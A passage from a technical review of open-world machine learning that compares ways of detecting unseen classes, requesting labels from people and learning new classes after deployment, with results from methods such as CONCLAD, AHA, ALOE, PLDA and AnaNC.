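| Random choice among flagged inputs | 12.9 | 66% | 7.2 | 72% |
| Most unfamiliar at first, then chosen with the retrained classifier | 14.4 | 68% | 13.7 | 77% |

The most unfamiliar inputs included more examples of the new class than a random selection of flagged inputs, but the classifier learned less from them. In another experiment, Sasli and Coughlin divided the held-out Gravity Spy examples into those the detector had flagged and those it had missed. After one labelled example, the classifier recognised 69% of the flagged ones and 24% of the missed ones. This suggests that extra labels for very unfamiliar inputs help less because they mostly cover a part of the class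 that the classifier already recognises.

The policy in the last row ranks inputs by unfamiliarity until it has two labelled examples of the new class. It then samples from the inputs that the retrained classifier assigns to that class. In a separate test on electrocardiograms, switching did not improve results with ten labels.

The difference between policies looked larger when every label went to the new class. In that test, it took about 18 of the most unfamiliar Gravity Spy examples to match ten random ones. But an operator can't sample at random from a class that nobody has found yet, so the mixed test is more realistic. If inputs arrive in random order, a system that sends flagged inputs for labelling as they arrive, until its budget runs out, comes close to the random choice in the second row.

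### CONCLAD

CONCLAD combines label requests with pseudo-labels. It was developed from incDFM, a 2022 method by Rios and colleagues that had no labeller and assumed that each batch of inputs contained exactly one new class. incDFM selected the inputs least like any known class, fitted a PCA to them, and used it to find more inputs of the same kind over several rounds. It gave every selected input the same new pseudo-label, so it would have merged leopards and wild dogs into one class if a batch contained both.

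Rios, Ndiour and colleagues (2024), in *CONCLAD*, removed this assumption by asking a labeller about a small number of inputs. The system works as follows:

1. Before deployment, it fits one PCA to the features of each known class. The network that produces the features stays frozen.
2. When a batch arrives, the system computes how badly the PCA of each known class reconstructs each input, and keeps the smallest error. It sends the labeller a few inputs drawn at random from those above a threshold.
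3. It fits a rough PCA to each new class that the labeller named. It also trains a small classifier, the pseudo-labeller, to tell these new classes apart.
4. For each remaining input, it computes the ratio defined below and sorts the input as confidently new, confidently known or ambiguous.
5. Among the inputs above the threshold, the 20% with the highest ratios receive pseudo-labels. Ambiguous inputs go to the labeller while the budget lasts.
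6. It refits the PCAs and the pseudo-labeller with all the labels and pseudo-labels so far, then returns to step 4. It stops when no input is above the threshold.

At the end, the system stores a PCA for each new class and no longer treats that class as new. The ratio in round $i$ is

$$q_i(z) = \frac{\min_k \text{FRE}_k(z)}{\text{FRE}_m^{(i-1)}(z)}$$

where $k$ runs over the known classes and $m$ is the new class that the pseudo-labeller chose for the input. The numerator is the reconstruction error from step 2, and the denominator is the error under the new class's PCA from the previous round. A high ratio indicates a new class, so the corresponding familiarity score is $-q_i$.

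Suppose an input has an error of 6 for the nearest known class and 2 for the predicted new one. The ratio of the first error to the second is 3, so the input is probably new. If the errors were reversed, the ratio would be 0.33 and the input would probably be known. An input from a new class that the labeller hasn't seen yet might have errors of 6 and 5, since it resembles neither the known classes nor the new ones found so far. Its ratio of 1.2 could make it ambiguous, and requesting its label would then reveal the missing class.

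The threshold is two standard deviations above the mean ratio for a validation set of known inputs. An input counts as more ambiguous the closer its ratio is to this threshold. The validation set includes inputs that the detector selected as new in earlier batches, so its mistakes in those batches can affect the threshold.

### What the labels and pseudo-labels contributed

The main experiments used labelling budgets of about 0.3% to 1.25% of each batch. A budget of 0.625% allows about 19 labels in a batch of 3,000 inputs. If the batch contains five new classes, that is an average of fewer than four labels per new class, even if none are used on known classes.

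Rios and colleagues tested CONCLAD on 50 ImageNet classes from outside the standard 1,000, 20 plant species, ten kinds of land use in satellite images, and the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100. The budget was 0.625% for the ImageNet and satellite images and 1.25% for the other two. These are the average AUROCs over all batches with one of the two networks they used:

| Version | ImageNet | Plants | Satellite images | CIFAR-100 | Average |
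|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCLAD | 0.960 | 0.736 | 0.993 | 0.806 | 0.874 |
| Requests for the most unfamiliar inputs | 0.895 | 0.710 | 0.976 | 0.819 | 0.850 |
| Random requests | 0.887 | 0.659 | 0.989 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| One round only | 0.895 | 0.682 | 0.805 | 0.664 | 0.762 |
| No pseudo-labels | 0.772 | 0.654 | 0.756 | 0.641 | 0.706 |

Removing the pseudo-labels lowered the average AUROC by 0.168, and using a single round lowered it by 0.112. The paper reports these as decreases of 16.8% and 11.2%, but they are percentage points. The choice of which inputs to send for labelling mattered much less. This is probably because three or four labelled examples are too few for a useful PCA, so most of the examples have to come from pseudo-labels.

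CONCLAD works on batches of inputs. It ranks inputs against each other and returns to the same ones in every round, so on a live stream it would have to collect inputs before processing them.

The batches also contain one new input for every two known ones, a far higher share than in Gorongosa. If the scores of known inputs follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them lie above the threshold. A batch of 3,000 inputs would then have about 46 known inputs and up to 1,000 new ones above the threshold, so up to 96% of the first requests would go to new classes. In a batch of 10,000 inputs with 1% new, about 225 known inputs and at most 100 new ones would lie above the threshold, so at most 31% of the first requests would go to new classes.

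### Ambiguous inputs

The same team found an advantage for ambiguous inputs in two related systems. *CUAL* (Rios, Ndiour and colleagues, 2024) uses CONCLAD's ratio to choose training examples for a classifier. Across four datasets, requesting labels for ambiguous inputs gave an average accuracy of 75.1%, compared with 68.8% for the most unfamiliar inputs and 67.5% for random ones. Training on the true label of every input gave about 83%. Without pseudo-labels, accuracy was about 60%, and only 70.9% even with eight times as many labels.

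*Uncertainty Quantification in Continual Open-World Learning* (Rios, Sydir and colleagues, 2024), which presents COUQ, gives the most direct comparison of labelling policies. Labelling every input confidently classified as new produced an average AUROC of 0.904 on five datasets. Labelling only 1.25% of inputs, split evenly between ambiguous and confidently new ones, gave 0.882. With the same budget, choosing inputs at random gave 0.863 and choosing the most unfamiliar ones gave 0.833. In a batch of 3,000 inputs, 1,000 of them new, the first policy could require up to 1,000 labels, while the others would use about 38. The first policy therefore brought little improvement for the number of extra labels it could require.

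Bai, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, reached the opposite conclusion about ambiguous inputs. Their pool contained 40% ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 50% CIFAR-10 images with added noise and 10% pictures of textures, which were the unseen inputs. They compared several methods of choosing 100 inputs to label, and trained a new detector with the labels. Choosing the 100 most unfamiliar inputs yielded 43 textures and an FPR95 of 22.2%. Choosing the 100 inputs nearest the threshold yielded only six textures, fewer than the ten expected from a random draw, and an FPR95 of 41.7%. A mixture of the two methods yielded 24 textures and an FPR95 of 36.2%.

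The different shares of unseen inputs may explain part of this disagreement, because when new classes are rare, an input with a borderline score is almost certainly known. In the simulation that Vishwakarma and colleagues used for FSAT, the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs is about −1.1. If a third of all inputs are unseen, as in CONCLAD's batches, about 48% of the inputs with exactly that score are unseen. That share falls to 17% if 10% of all inputs are unseen, and to about 2% if 1% are.

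Bai and colleagues chose all 100 inputs in one round, using a classifier trained only on known classes, whereas CONCLAD's ratio also uses labels from earlier rounds. The experiments also differed in difficulty, because textures are easier to distinguish from CIFAR-10 images than one plant species is from another.

The number of labels also had a large effect. When Bai and colleagues raised the budget from 100 to 1,000 labels, FPR95 fell from 22.2% to 4.9%. Choosing 1,000 inputs at random gave 9.5%, and choosing by the energy score gave 10.9%, so picking the most unfamiliar inputs is no better than picking at random if the score is poorly suited to the task.

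### AHA and the balance point

*AHA* (Bai, Zhang and Nowak, 2024) also uses a pool that mixes ordinary known inputs, known classes with a changed appearance (such as a dog in a raincoat), and unseen classes (such as a fox). The detector easily confuses the last two groups. *AHA* searches for the score at which they are equally common, instead of assuming that ambiguous inputs lie at the usual threshold.

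AHA finds this point with a noisy binary search. Some inputs from the rarer group occur at every score, so a single label can be misleading, and the search can't safely halve the range after each one as an ordinary binary search would. It instead keeps a range that contains the balance point with high probability, and narrows it as labels accumulate. AHA then uses the rest of the budget to label equal numbers of inputs from each side of the point.

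With a few hundred labels, AHA had an average FPR95 of 3.5% on five collections, compared with 19.3% for SCONE, which learns from the same kind of pool without having any of it labelled. Accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance was 90.0%, up from 85.0% with SCONE. However, the earlier method of Bai, Du and colleagues, which sends the most unfamiliar inputs for labelling, performed about as well as AHA. On the three collections that both papers report in detail, AHA's FPR95s were 0.08%, 0.02% and 5.63%, and the earlier method's were 0.12%, 0.07% and 4.91%. Most of the improvement over SCONE therefore seems to come from having labels at all.

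When the balance rule covers all known and unseen inputs in the FSAT simulation, the two policies can select the same inputs. If 1% of inputs are unseen, the balance point is a score of about −6.6, close to the unseen inputs' average of −6, so the most ambiguous inputs are also among the most unfamiliar.

AHA assumes a fixed pool that it can search repeatedly. On a stream, the balance point would move whenever the share of unseen inputs changed or the system learned a new class.

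### Finding new classes or improving known ones

Finding new classes and improving recognition of known ones often require labels for different inputs. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Active Learning in the Open World*, studied this conflict on image collections in which some classes are much rarer than others. They found that the inputs with the highest unfamiliarity scores often came from only a few of the missing classes. A system that sends only those inputs for labelling could collect hundreds of leopard labels before it finds the first wild dog.

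ALOE first groups the unlabelled inputs by their features, making at least twice as many groups as there are label requests. It then ranks the groups by the share of inputs that the detector flags and sends the most unfamiliar input in each of the top groups for labelling. Filtering the inputs with the detector before grouping them worked less well because the filter removed many classes too early.

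ALOE started with labelled examples of ten of the 1,000 classes in a version of ImageNet. The researchers averaged accuracy over all 1,000 classes, counting any class without labels as 0%. After 3,000 labels, ALOE reached 51.7%, compared with 43.8% for GALAXY, a method designed for collections with rare classes, and 39.1% for labelling randomly chosen inputs. GALAXY overtook ALOE at about 7,000 labels, when ALOE had found most of the classes. After 10,000 labels, GALAXY reached 63.1% and ALOE 61.7%.

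An operator can't easily tell when to make this switch, because nobody knows how many classes are still missing. Xie and colleagues suggest alternating between the two aims, first finding and learning the common classes and then moving on to rarer ones. On a stream, the search can never end completely, since a new class may appear at any time.

Much work on active learning with unknown classes aims instead to improve accuracy only on the known classes, and treats labelling examples of the unknown ones as a waste. *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (2026) points out that ordinary active learning requests labels for inputs on which the classifier is unsure, and that these often include inputs from unknown classes.

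E²OAL, the method in *Revisiting Unknowns* (Zong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), uses such labels instead of discarding them. It trains an additional part of the network on known and unknown classes together, which improves recognition of the known ones. It still requests labels mainly for inputs that probably belong to known classes, so an operator looking for new classes would have to reverse that filter.

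*TypiCore (2026)* addresses a related problem in class-incremental learning on time series, which is how to choose the labelled examples that the system stores for later training. It alternates between typical and varied inputs so that the stored examples represent each class and cover its range. Sasli and Coughlin's results suggest that a system also needs varied examples when it learns a new class.

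### Who answers the request

According to *Rethinking human in the loop for artificial augmented intelligence* (AIhub, 2022), a wildlife model needs new human labels before it can recognise a new species, however well it performed on earlier tests. The labels may come from a co-worker who uses the system every day, an outside expert or a volunteer. A park ranger may answer quickly and know which animals live nearby, but identifying a rare insect may require a specialist.

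Some labels require a measurement. In astronomy, experts may have to record the spectrum of a new object to identify it, so telescope time limits the number of labels. For Gravity Spy, volunteers on the citizen-science platform Zooniverse contributed the classifications. An operator can send the same input to several volunteers and compare their answers. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two out of three will be right 97.2% of the time. This requires three times as many answers, and the gain shrinks if everyone confuses the same two classes.

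Another agent can also supply the label if it has already learned the missing class. For example, a camera system in a neighbouring park may recognise wild dogs. But that system has to reject inputs it doesn't recognise, or it will return a wrong name for an animal that neither system has learned.

A vision-language model such as CLIP can match a photograph to a supplied list of names, but it can't choose the right name if the list doesn't include it. A model that writes its own answer can produce a name that isn't on the list, but that name may be wrong or too general.

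A labeller's accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to its accuracy on label requests, because the system selects unusual or difficult inputs. An operator can measure accuracy on the requests by sending a random sample of the answered ones to an expert. If 90 out of 100 answers are correct, a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy is roughly 84% to 96%. If the labeller is a model, asking it again may not correct its errors, since it can give the same wrong name each time.

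The tests of CONCLAD, ALOE and the ranking by unfamiliarity used benchmark labels as the labeller's answers. They therefore compare the policies on the assumption that the labeller answers for every input the system selects.

### Missing and inconsistent names

The labelling form can itself cause errors. If it offers only the known classes, any label for an input from an unseen class is wrong, like "electric ray" for the Denison barb. To avoid this, Bai and colleagues add an option for inputs that belong to none of the known classes. This answer is enough to train a detector or adjust a threshold, but adding a class also requires a name, or at least a way to group such inputs.

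A ranger who answers "I don't know" may be certain that an animal is not on the list without knowing what it is, or may be unable to see the animal clearly. It helps to record these as separate answers because FSAT can use only the first, which establishes that the input belongs to an unseen class. Leaving out many unclear inputs may bias the estimated false acceptance rate if the system accepts them more or less often than clear ones. The Gorongosa categories "unknown antelope" and "unknown bird" let a labeller record the broad group when the exact species is unclear.

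Synonyms can keep a class from becoming known. One labeller may write "African wild dog", another "painted wolf" and a third "*Lycaon pictus*", the scientific name. If each labeller gives ten such answers, the species has 30 labelled examples, enough to count as known under the rule of Kaymak and colleagues. But if the system treats the names as three classes, all three remain emerging. An operator can prevent this with a fixed vocabulary and a table of synonyms.

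When a system has already formed its own groups of new inputs, the labeller's classes have to be matched to those groups. *Active Generalized Category Discovery (2024)* includes an algorithm that maps the labeller's classes onto the model's. *TALON (2026)* describes a method that discovers classes on a stream without a labeller, and leaves naming, merging and filtering those classes with human feedback to future work.

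Labellers may also answer at different levels of detail. One may write "antelope" and another "nyala", a species of antelope. If the system stores the two as unrelated classes, it has to learn a distinction that doesn't exist. A hierarchy of classes lets it keep "antelope" as a partial answer and request the species later. The level of detail the operator chooses also affects how hard detection is. CONCLAD's AUROC was 0.993 for broad types of land use and 0.736 for plant species, although the datasets also differed in other ways.

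### Delay, fatigue and wrong labels

Labelling delays add up when a policy chooses inputs in rounds. CONCLAD uses the answers from each round to choose the next inputs, so five rounds take ten days if each set of answers takes two days. Asking for all the labels at once would avoid the wait between rounds, but CONCLAD's single-round version had a much lower AUROC. A random audit doesn't have this problem because its choice of inputs doesn't depend on earlier answers.

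While waiting for a label, a system can store uncertain inputs instead of requesting a label for each one. *AnyNovel*, a method for recognising people's activities in a data stream, collects inputs in a buffer and classifies them as existing, novel or unknown once it has enough evidence or the buffer is full. It requests labels only for the most uncertain data. If 40 photographs of the same new animal arrive before the first label, grouping them could replace 40 requests with a few. However, a new class has to produce several similar inputs before the system requests a label for it.

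Fatigue is a particular concern when most requests are false alarms. In the example with 590 flags, about five out of six flagged inputs belong to a known class, and a tired labeller may start to accept whatever name the system suggests. That name is always wrong for an input from an unseen class. If the labeller accepts it, a correctly flagged input becomes a false acceptance, and the system then learns from the wrong name. Hiding the suggestion until the labeller has given a first answer would reduce this risk.

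*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox (2026)* assumes that a label's accuracy depends on the labeller's effort, since people may rely on AI assistance. It links payment to sentinels, which are usually test items with known answers hidden among the real ones, and keeps the expected cost within a budget. Sentinels for label requests should include items from new classes as well as known ones, because a labeller could otherwise pass every test by copying the classifier.

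A wrong label does more damage when its class has few labels. If three out of 30 labelled wild dogs are really jackals, the stored class mean moves about a tenth of the way towards the mean for jackals. With four labels, a single error moves it a quarter of the way. In CONCLAD, the error also enters the training data of the pseudo-labeller, which can then repeat it on inputs that no person checks. Requiring 30 labels before a class counts as known gives some protection against such errors and stops a single misspelt name from becoming a known class.

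The query policy affects how many of the "new" labels are wrong. Suppose a labeller mistakes 2% of known inputs for new ones and recognises every unseen input. Labelling all 10,000 inputs in the example would produce 198 false "new" labels and 100 correct ones, while labelling only the 590 flagged inputs would produce about ten false ones and 95 correct ones. A second labeller would catch most of those ten false labels by checking just the 105 inputs labelled "new".

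## Learning a new class from its first labelled examples

After the first answer to a label request, the system has a name and one example of the new class. One photograph is far too little to retrain a network on, so the system needs another way to recognise the next example. Kaymak and colleagues use PLDA ("post-deployment learning based on linear discriminant analysis"). Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is a classical method that treats the features of each class as normally distributed and assumes that all classes vary in the same way around their means. It assigns an input to the class whose mean is nearest in Mahalanobis distance.

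### The steps of PLDA

Before deployment, a pretrained network turns every training image into features. PLDA computes one mean for each known class and a single covariance matrix for all of them. Neither the network nor the matrix changes after that. The system then handles each input on the stream as follows:

1. The network computes the input's features $z$.
2. The system measures the distance from $z$ to the mean of every known and every emerging class.
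3. It flags the input if the familiarity score is below the threshold or if the nearest mean belongs to an emerging class. Otherwise, it assigns the input to the nearest known class.
4. It requests a label for the flagged input.
5. If the label is one of the original classes, nothing changes. If the label is new, the system creates an emerging class with $z$ as its mean. If the label is a class added since deployment, the system updates that class's mean $\mu$, where $n$ is the number of examples so far:

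$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{n\mu + z}{n+1}$$

6. After 30 updates, an emerging class becomes known.

The formula gives the exact mean of all the labelled examples, so the system doesn't need to store them. An update takes less than 15 milliseconds and doesn't change the mean of any other class.

The paper's text includes the emerging classes in the familiarity score, but its formulas use only the known ones. Both versions flag the same inputs. If the nearest mean belongs to a known class, the two scores are equal, and if it belongs to an emerging class, the system flags the input regardless of the score.

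### A worked example

Suppose the covariance matrix is the identity, so the Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance. Two known classes have means (0,0) and (4,0), and the system flags any input more than 3 units from both means.

An input arrives at (2,5). It is 5.39 units from each known mean, so the system flags it, and a person labels it "fox". Fox is now an emerging class with mean (2,5). The next input, at (3,6), is 1.41 units from the fox mean and 6.08 from the nearest known mean. The system flags it too, the person again labels it "fox", and the fox mean moves to (2.5,5.5).

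The alarm distance alone would have been enough to flag both of these foxes. The rule about emerging classes matters for a third fox at (3,2.8). It is 2.97 units from the known mean at (4,0), so a system that checked only the alarm distance would accept it as a member of that class. But the fox mean is closer, at 2.75 units, so PLDA flags the input and gains another labelled fox.

The same rule can cause false alarms. If the input at (3,2.8) had belonged to the class at (4,0), the flag would have been wrong, and the person's answer would not have changed the model. Once fox is a known class, the system would accept a similar input as a fox without asking anyone.

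Promoting a class can also stop the system from detecting classes that are still unseen. Suppose the fox mean stays at (2.5,5.5) and a jackal appears at (2.5,7.5), 2 units away. While fox is emerging, the system flags the jackal so a person can name it, but once fox is known, the system accepts the jackal as a fox.

### How many examples a mean needs

In two dimensions, one fox is a fairly good guide to where the next will be. The main network in the experiments, DINOv2, produces 768 features, and a mean based on one example is much less reliable there. To see why, rescale the features so that every class has a variance of 1 in each of $D$ directions. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the true mean of the new class and the mean of a known class. For an input from the new class, the expected squared distances are

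$$\text{to the known mean: } D + \delta^2, \qquad \text{to the new mean, estimated from } n \text{ examples: } D + \frac{D}{n}$$

The input therefore tends to be closer to its own class only when $n > D/\delta^2$. With 768 features and true means 10 units apart, this takes eight examples. With fewer, more than half of the foxes would be closer to the known mean than to the provisional fox mean, and only the alarm distance could flag them. With 30 examples, the true means need to be only about 5 units apart.

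This calculation assumes normally distributed features and an exact known mean, so the figures are rough. From these figures, the emerging-class rule appears to contribute little when a new class resembles a known one and has only its first few labels.

### One covariance matrix for every class

PLDA assumes that foxes vary in the same way as the classes the system knew at deployment. Kaymak and colleagues also tried a separate covariance matrix for each new class on CIFAR-100, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 82.9%. They suspect that the new classes had too few examples. A covariance matrix for 768 features has about 295,000 distinct entries, but 50 examples vary in at most 49 directions around their mean. The estimate has no variance in at least 719 directions, so the system can't compute a Mahalanobis distance from it without a correction.

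The combination of a frozen network, running means and a shared matrix is older than PLDA. Hayes and Kanan (2019), in *Lifelong Machine Learning with Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis*, used the same formula for the means and compared two ways of handling the matrix. One version kept it fixed. The other updated it after the $t$-th example, using the example's features $z$ and the mean $\mu_y$ of its class:

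$$\Sigma_{t+1} = \frac{t\,\Sigma_t + \Delta_t}{t+1}, \qquad \Delta_t = \frac{t}{t+1}\,(z-\mu_y)(z-\mu_y)^{\top}$$

The scores below are accuracy relative to a network trained offline, where 1 means equally accurate. On ImageNet, where the initial matrix was estimated from 100 classes, the fixed version scored 0.748 and the updated one 0.752. On CORe50, a collection of short videos of objects in ten categories, the initial matrix was estimated from only two classes. When the classes arrived one after another, the fixed version scored 0.916 and the updated one 0.958. A placeholder matrix filled with ones and never updated scored 0.967, higher than both versions that started from the two-class estimate.

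Kaymak and colleagues cite this work to support their fixed matrix, and it does support one for a system that starts with many classes, such as theirs, which started with 50 for CIFAR-100. An operator who starts with two or three classes may need another source for the matrix, and Hayes and Kanan suggest a large collection of unlabelled images.

Updating the matrix would change the distance from every input to every class, so a detector's earlier threshold would no longer give the same error rates. The labelled examples also come mostly from flagged inputs, which lie unusually far from the known classes, so updating the matrix with them would make it overestimate how much a typical class varies.

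Hayes and Kanan did not try to detect unseen classes, and their classifier as it stands couldn't do so. It gives each class $k$ the activation

$$a_k = \mu_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}M_k(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z$$

where $M_k(z)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance. As in the earlier two-class example, the last term doesn't affect which class wins, but it hides how far the input is from all of them. PLDA keeps the full distance, and can therefore use the same means and matrix for classification and detection.

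Three other methods extend streaming LDA. *Continual Learning with Deep Streaming Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (Khawand, Hanappe and Colliaux, 2023) blends each class's own matrix with the shared one. *XLDA* adapts streaming LDA to small devices and to more than 1,000 classes, and reports training up to 42 times faster by processing examples in batches. *ReMaD* (2026) computes class means and a shared matrix in a single pass over the training data, then uses them for both classification and detection without fine-tuning the network.

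### Results on two streams

Kaymak and colleagues tested PLDA on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with half the classes known at deployment. The system had 4,500 training images for each known class in CIFAR-10 and 450 in the other two datasets. Each stream contained 50 further images of every class, for totals of 500, 5,000 and 10,000 inputs respectively.

The main setup presented the stream in random order. Another stream introduced the new classes in five successive groups, each with a fifth of the known-class inputs, as if the system kept moving to new surroundings. The table gives the results with the relative Mahalanobis distance and those of two reference methods that learned from all the labelled data at once.

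| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection F-score, random order | 75.7 | 79.7 | 80.6 |
| Detection F-score, five groups | 76.4 | 77.8 | 79.1 |
| Final accuracy, random order | 96.7% | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| Final accuracy, five groups | 96.6% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Joint LDA (same frozen features) | 97.0% | 85.7% | 81.9% |
| Joint fine-tuning of the network | 93.2% | 89.7% | 85.9% |

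With inputs in random order, PLDA came within half a percentage point of joint LDA on every dataset. Learning one example at a time, and missing those that the detector accepted by mistake, therefore reduced accuracy very little. Freezing the network reduced it more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where joint fine-tuning was about four points better than joint LDA. On CIFAR-10, joint fine-tuning did worse than joint LDA, which the team attributes to the imbalance between 4,500 images for each known class and 50 for each new one.

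The final accuracy does not reflect most of the detection errors. If the system catches 40 of a class's 50 images, the class mean is almost as good as with all 50, but the operator still receives ten wrong answers. The team measured accuracy only after the whole stream had passed, when the mean of every new class had nearly stopped changing.

PLDA also did better than seven methods for learning from a stream, even though those methods skipped detection and received every label. MIR, which stores 5,000 old images and retrains on those it is most likely to forget, was the best of the seven on the random stream. It averaged 85.8%, against 87.9% for PLDA. When the new classes came in groups, MIR dropped to 77.9% and PLDA only to 87.4%. GACL, which computes its updates with a formula and stores no images, also barely changed with the order, averaging 80.8% on the random stream and 80.7% on the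 grouped one.

Hayes and Kanan had found that streaming LDA has a similar advantage over iCaRL, a method that stores 20 images per class and retrains the whole network. On ImageNet, streaming LDA with an updated matrix scored 0.752 after 30 minutes of computation, while iCaRL scored 0.692 after 62 hours on the same hardware.

The emerging-class rule raised PLDA's average F-score from 76.1 to 78.7 on the random stream. Most of the gain came from CIFAR-100, where the F-score rose from 74.5 to 79.7. On CIFAR-10 it rose by 0.2, which is no more than the variation between runs. The CIFAR-10 stream never has more than five emerging classes, and perhaps few of their images fall within range of a known class. Average final accuracy rose from 87.4% to 87.9%.

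### When an emerging class becomes known

The team tried promotion after 10 to 50 updates. Waiting longer improved accuracy on the new classes but slightly lowered it on the original ones, because each input had more candidate classes. They settled on 30 updates, where overall accuracy levelled off. Compared with a limit of 50, this required 26% fewer label requests and lowered accuracy by 0.36 points.

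The stream contained only 50 images of each new class, so with a limit of 50, a class could become known only if the system flagged all 50. The saving is therefore measured against a setting with almost no promotion. With a limit of 30 and a detector that catches 80% of a new class, promotion comes after about 38 of the 50 images, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the detector performs once the new classes have been known for a long time.

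A fixed count also doesn't measure how varied the examples are. Thirty photographs of one fox taken within a minute would satisfy the rule, even if they all showed the animal in the same pose and light. An operator could guard against this by counting separate encounters instead of photographs.

Rare classes may never reach the limit. The Gorongosa system flagged only 20 wild dog photographs, so under PLDA's rule, wild dog would still have been an emerging class at the end. This does little harm, because the system would request at most one label for each of the very few further wild dog photographs. For a common animal, however, each week of delay could mean hundreds of unnecessary requests.

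### The threshold and the test conditions

Kaymak and colleagues report thresholds of 0.012 for the relative Mahalanobis distance and 4.9 for the plain distance, but the two numbers appear to be swapped. The familiarity score for the plain distance is one divided by the distance to the nearest known mean, so a score of 4.9 would require a distance of about 0.2. With 768 normally distributed features, members of a class lie about 28 units from their mean, so the system would flag practically everything. A threshold of 0.012 corresponds to a distance of 83, which is possible. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the team's published code before using either number.

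The team tuned both thresholds by hand with labelled examples of unseen classes. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), which describes a system that identifies drones by their radio signals, sets the limits from known classes alone. Each class $k$ has its own covariance matrix and its own maximum distance:

$$\tau_k = \text{mean distance}_k + 3 \times \text{standard deviation of distances}_k$$

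If the distances follow a normal distribution, this rule rejects about one in 700 members of the class. Like any threshold set from known classes alone, it doesn't limit false acceptances. It also needs enough examples to estimate the spread of each class, so it doesn't work for a class with only three examples.

The test was also easier than most real streams because new classes were common and the labels came from the datasets. A wrong label would do lasting damage in PLDA because the system keeps only the mean and count. It can't later remove a bad example unless it has stored that example's features separately.

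### New classes that the frozen features don't separate

PLDA can put a new class's mean anywhere in the feature space, but it can't separate classes that the features don't distinguish. How well frozen features work depends heavily on the kind of class. In *Continual Out-of-Distribution Detection with Analytic Neural Collapse*, Momeni, Xiao and Liu (2026) adapted a pretrained network to the first of ten batches of classes and then froze it. After each batch, they tested how well distances in the feature space separated the classes learned so far from those still to come. The plain Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.825 on CIFAR-100, 0.643 on bird species and 0.605 on car models.

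After the last batch, the same distances could still classify cars, with the nearest mean correct for 78% of test images across 196 models. Features that distinguish classes quite well once each has a mean can therefore be little help in detecting a new one, so an operator can't infer from high classification accuracy that the detector will notice new classes.

The method that Momeni and colleagues propose, AnaNC, rearranges the frozen features with a formula. It first passes them through a layer of fixed random weights to produce 5,000 new features. It then finds the linear map that brings all the examples of a class as close as possible to one target point, with the targets for different classes spaced equally far apart. Networks trained for a long time on a fixed list of classes tend to develop this arrangement by themselves, which researchers call neural collapse. The map is

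$$W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} H$$

where $G$ adds up the products of the 5,000 features with one another over all examples so far, $H$ combines the class means and counts with the target points, and $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. New examples only add to these sums, so the method needs no old images.

AnaNC raised the AUROC to 0.869 on CIFAR-100, 0.831 on birds and 0.818 on cars, so it helped most where the plain distance was weakest. Detection was still far from reliable, because catching 95% of inputs from unseen classes would have meant flagging about 70% of inputs from known ones, averaged over four datasets. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) reports similar difficulty in an offline test on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings of ImageNet classes. With 160 classes known and 40 unseen, every score tested had an FPR95 close to or above 80%.

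AnaNC may also be less suited than PLDA to learning a class from its first few labels. Its formula weights each class by the number of examples in that class, so a class with one example would have very little influence on the map. Each new class also moves the target points of all the others, which changes their scores and makes the old threshold unreliable. The experiments don't test either problem, because every class arrived with its full set of labelled images.

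| Method | What it keeps for each new class | What all classes share | Detects unseen classes | How labelled examples arrived in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming LDA (Hayes and Kanan) | Mean and count | Covariance matrix, fixed or updated | No | One at a time |
| PLDA (Kaymak and colleagues) | Mean and count | Fixed covariance matrix | Yes | One at a time, after a flag |
| AnaNC (Momeni and colleagues) | Two means and a count | Random weights and a matrix of 5,000 × 5,000 sums | Yes | In ten batches of complete classes |

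### Learning after deployment as a research programme

PLDA and AnaNC both come from Bing Liu's group at the University of Illinois Chicago, which has worked on classifiers for an open-ended list of classes since at least 2016. The group's overview, *Open-World Machine Learning and Classification*, divides the work into three tasks: rejecting inputs from unseen classes, finding out what those classes are, and learning them without retraining from scratch.

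When *Learning on the Job* (Liu, 2020) set out the programme, the second task had received the least attention. Liu's example is a hotel robot that greets guests by name. When it meets a new guest, it asks for the person's name, takes several pictures and learns to recognise the person. All the pictures show the same person, so one answer labels them all. PLDA needs a separate answer for each example, so a robot using it would have to ask the guest's name 30 times before the guest counted as known. However, the pictures from one meeting would all look alike, so they would be less useful than the same number from different days.

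Liu also proposes ways to learn without asking anyone. A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar black patch on the road could watch the cars ahead and, if they drive over it safely, infer that it is harmless. This would not tell the car what the patch is, so a classifier would still need a label from another source.

*AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) adds a step between detection and the label request, where the system decides what kind of new thing it has found and whether to learn it. The hotel robot would learn the name of a person with luggage, ignore someone without any, and call an employee if it saw an unfamiliar animal. A similar filter could spare a labeller many requests on a camera stream, where PLDA requests a label for every flagged input. But the filter needs to recognise broad categories reliably, and a mistake would hide a new class from the labeller.

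They also distinguish a new object from a familiar one in an unexpected place, such as a deer in a busy city street. PLDA compares an input only with class means, so it cannot separately recognise an unusual setting. It might accept the deer, or flag it because the background changed the input's features. If it flagged the deer, the label "deer" would leave the model unchanged.

The programme also treats detection as part of learning. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that a system can't do well at class-incremental learning without good detection. A model that has learned its classes in several batches has to work out which batch an input belongs to before it can choose the right class within that batch. To do this, it must reject the input for all the other batches, even if no unseen class ever appears.

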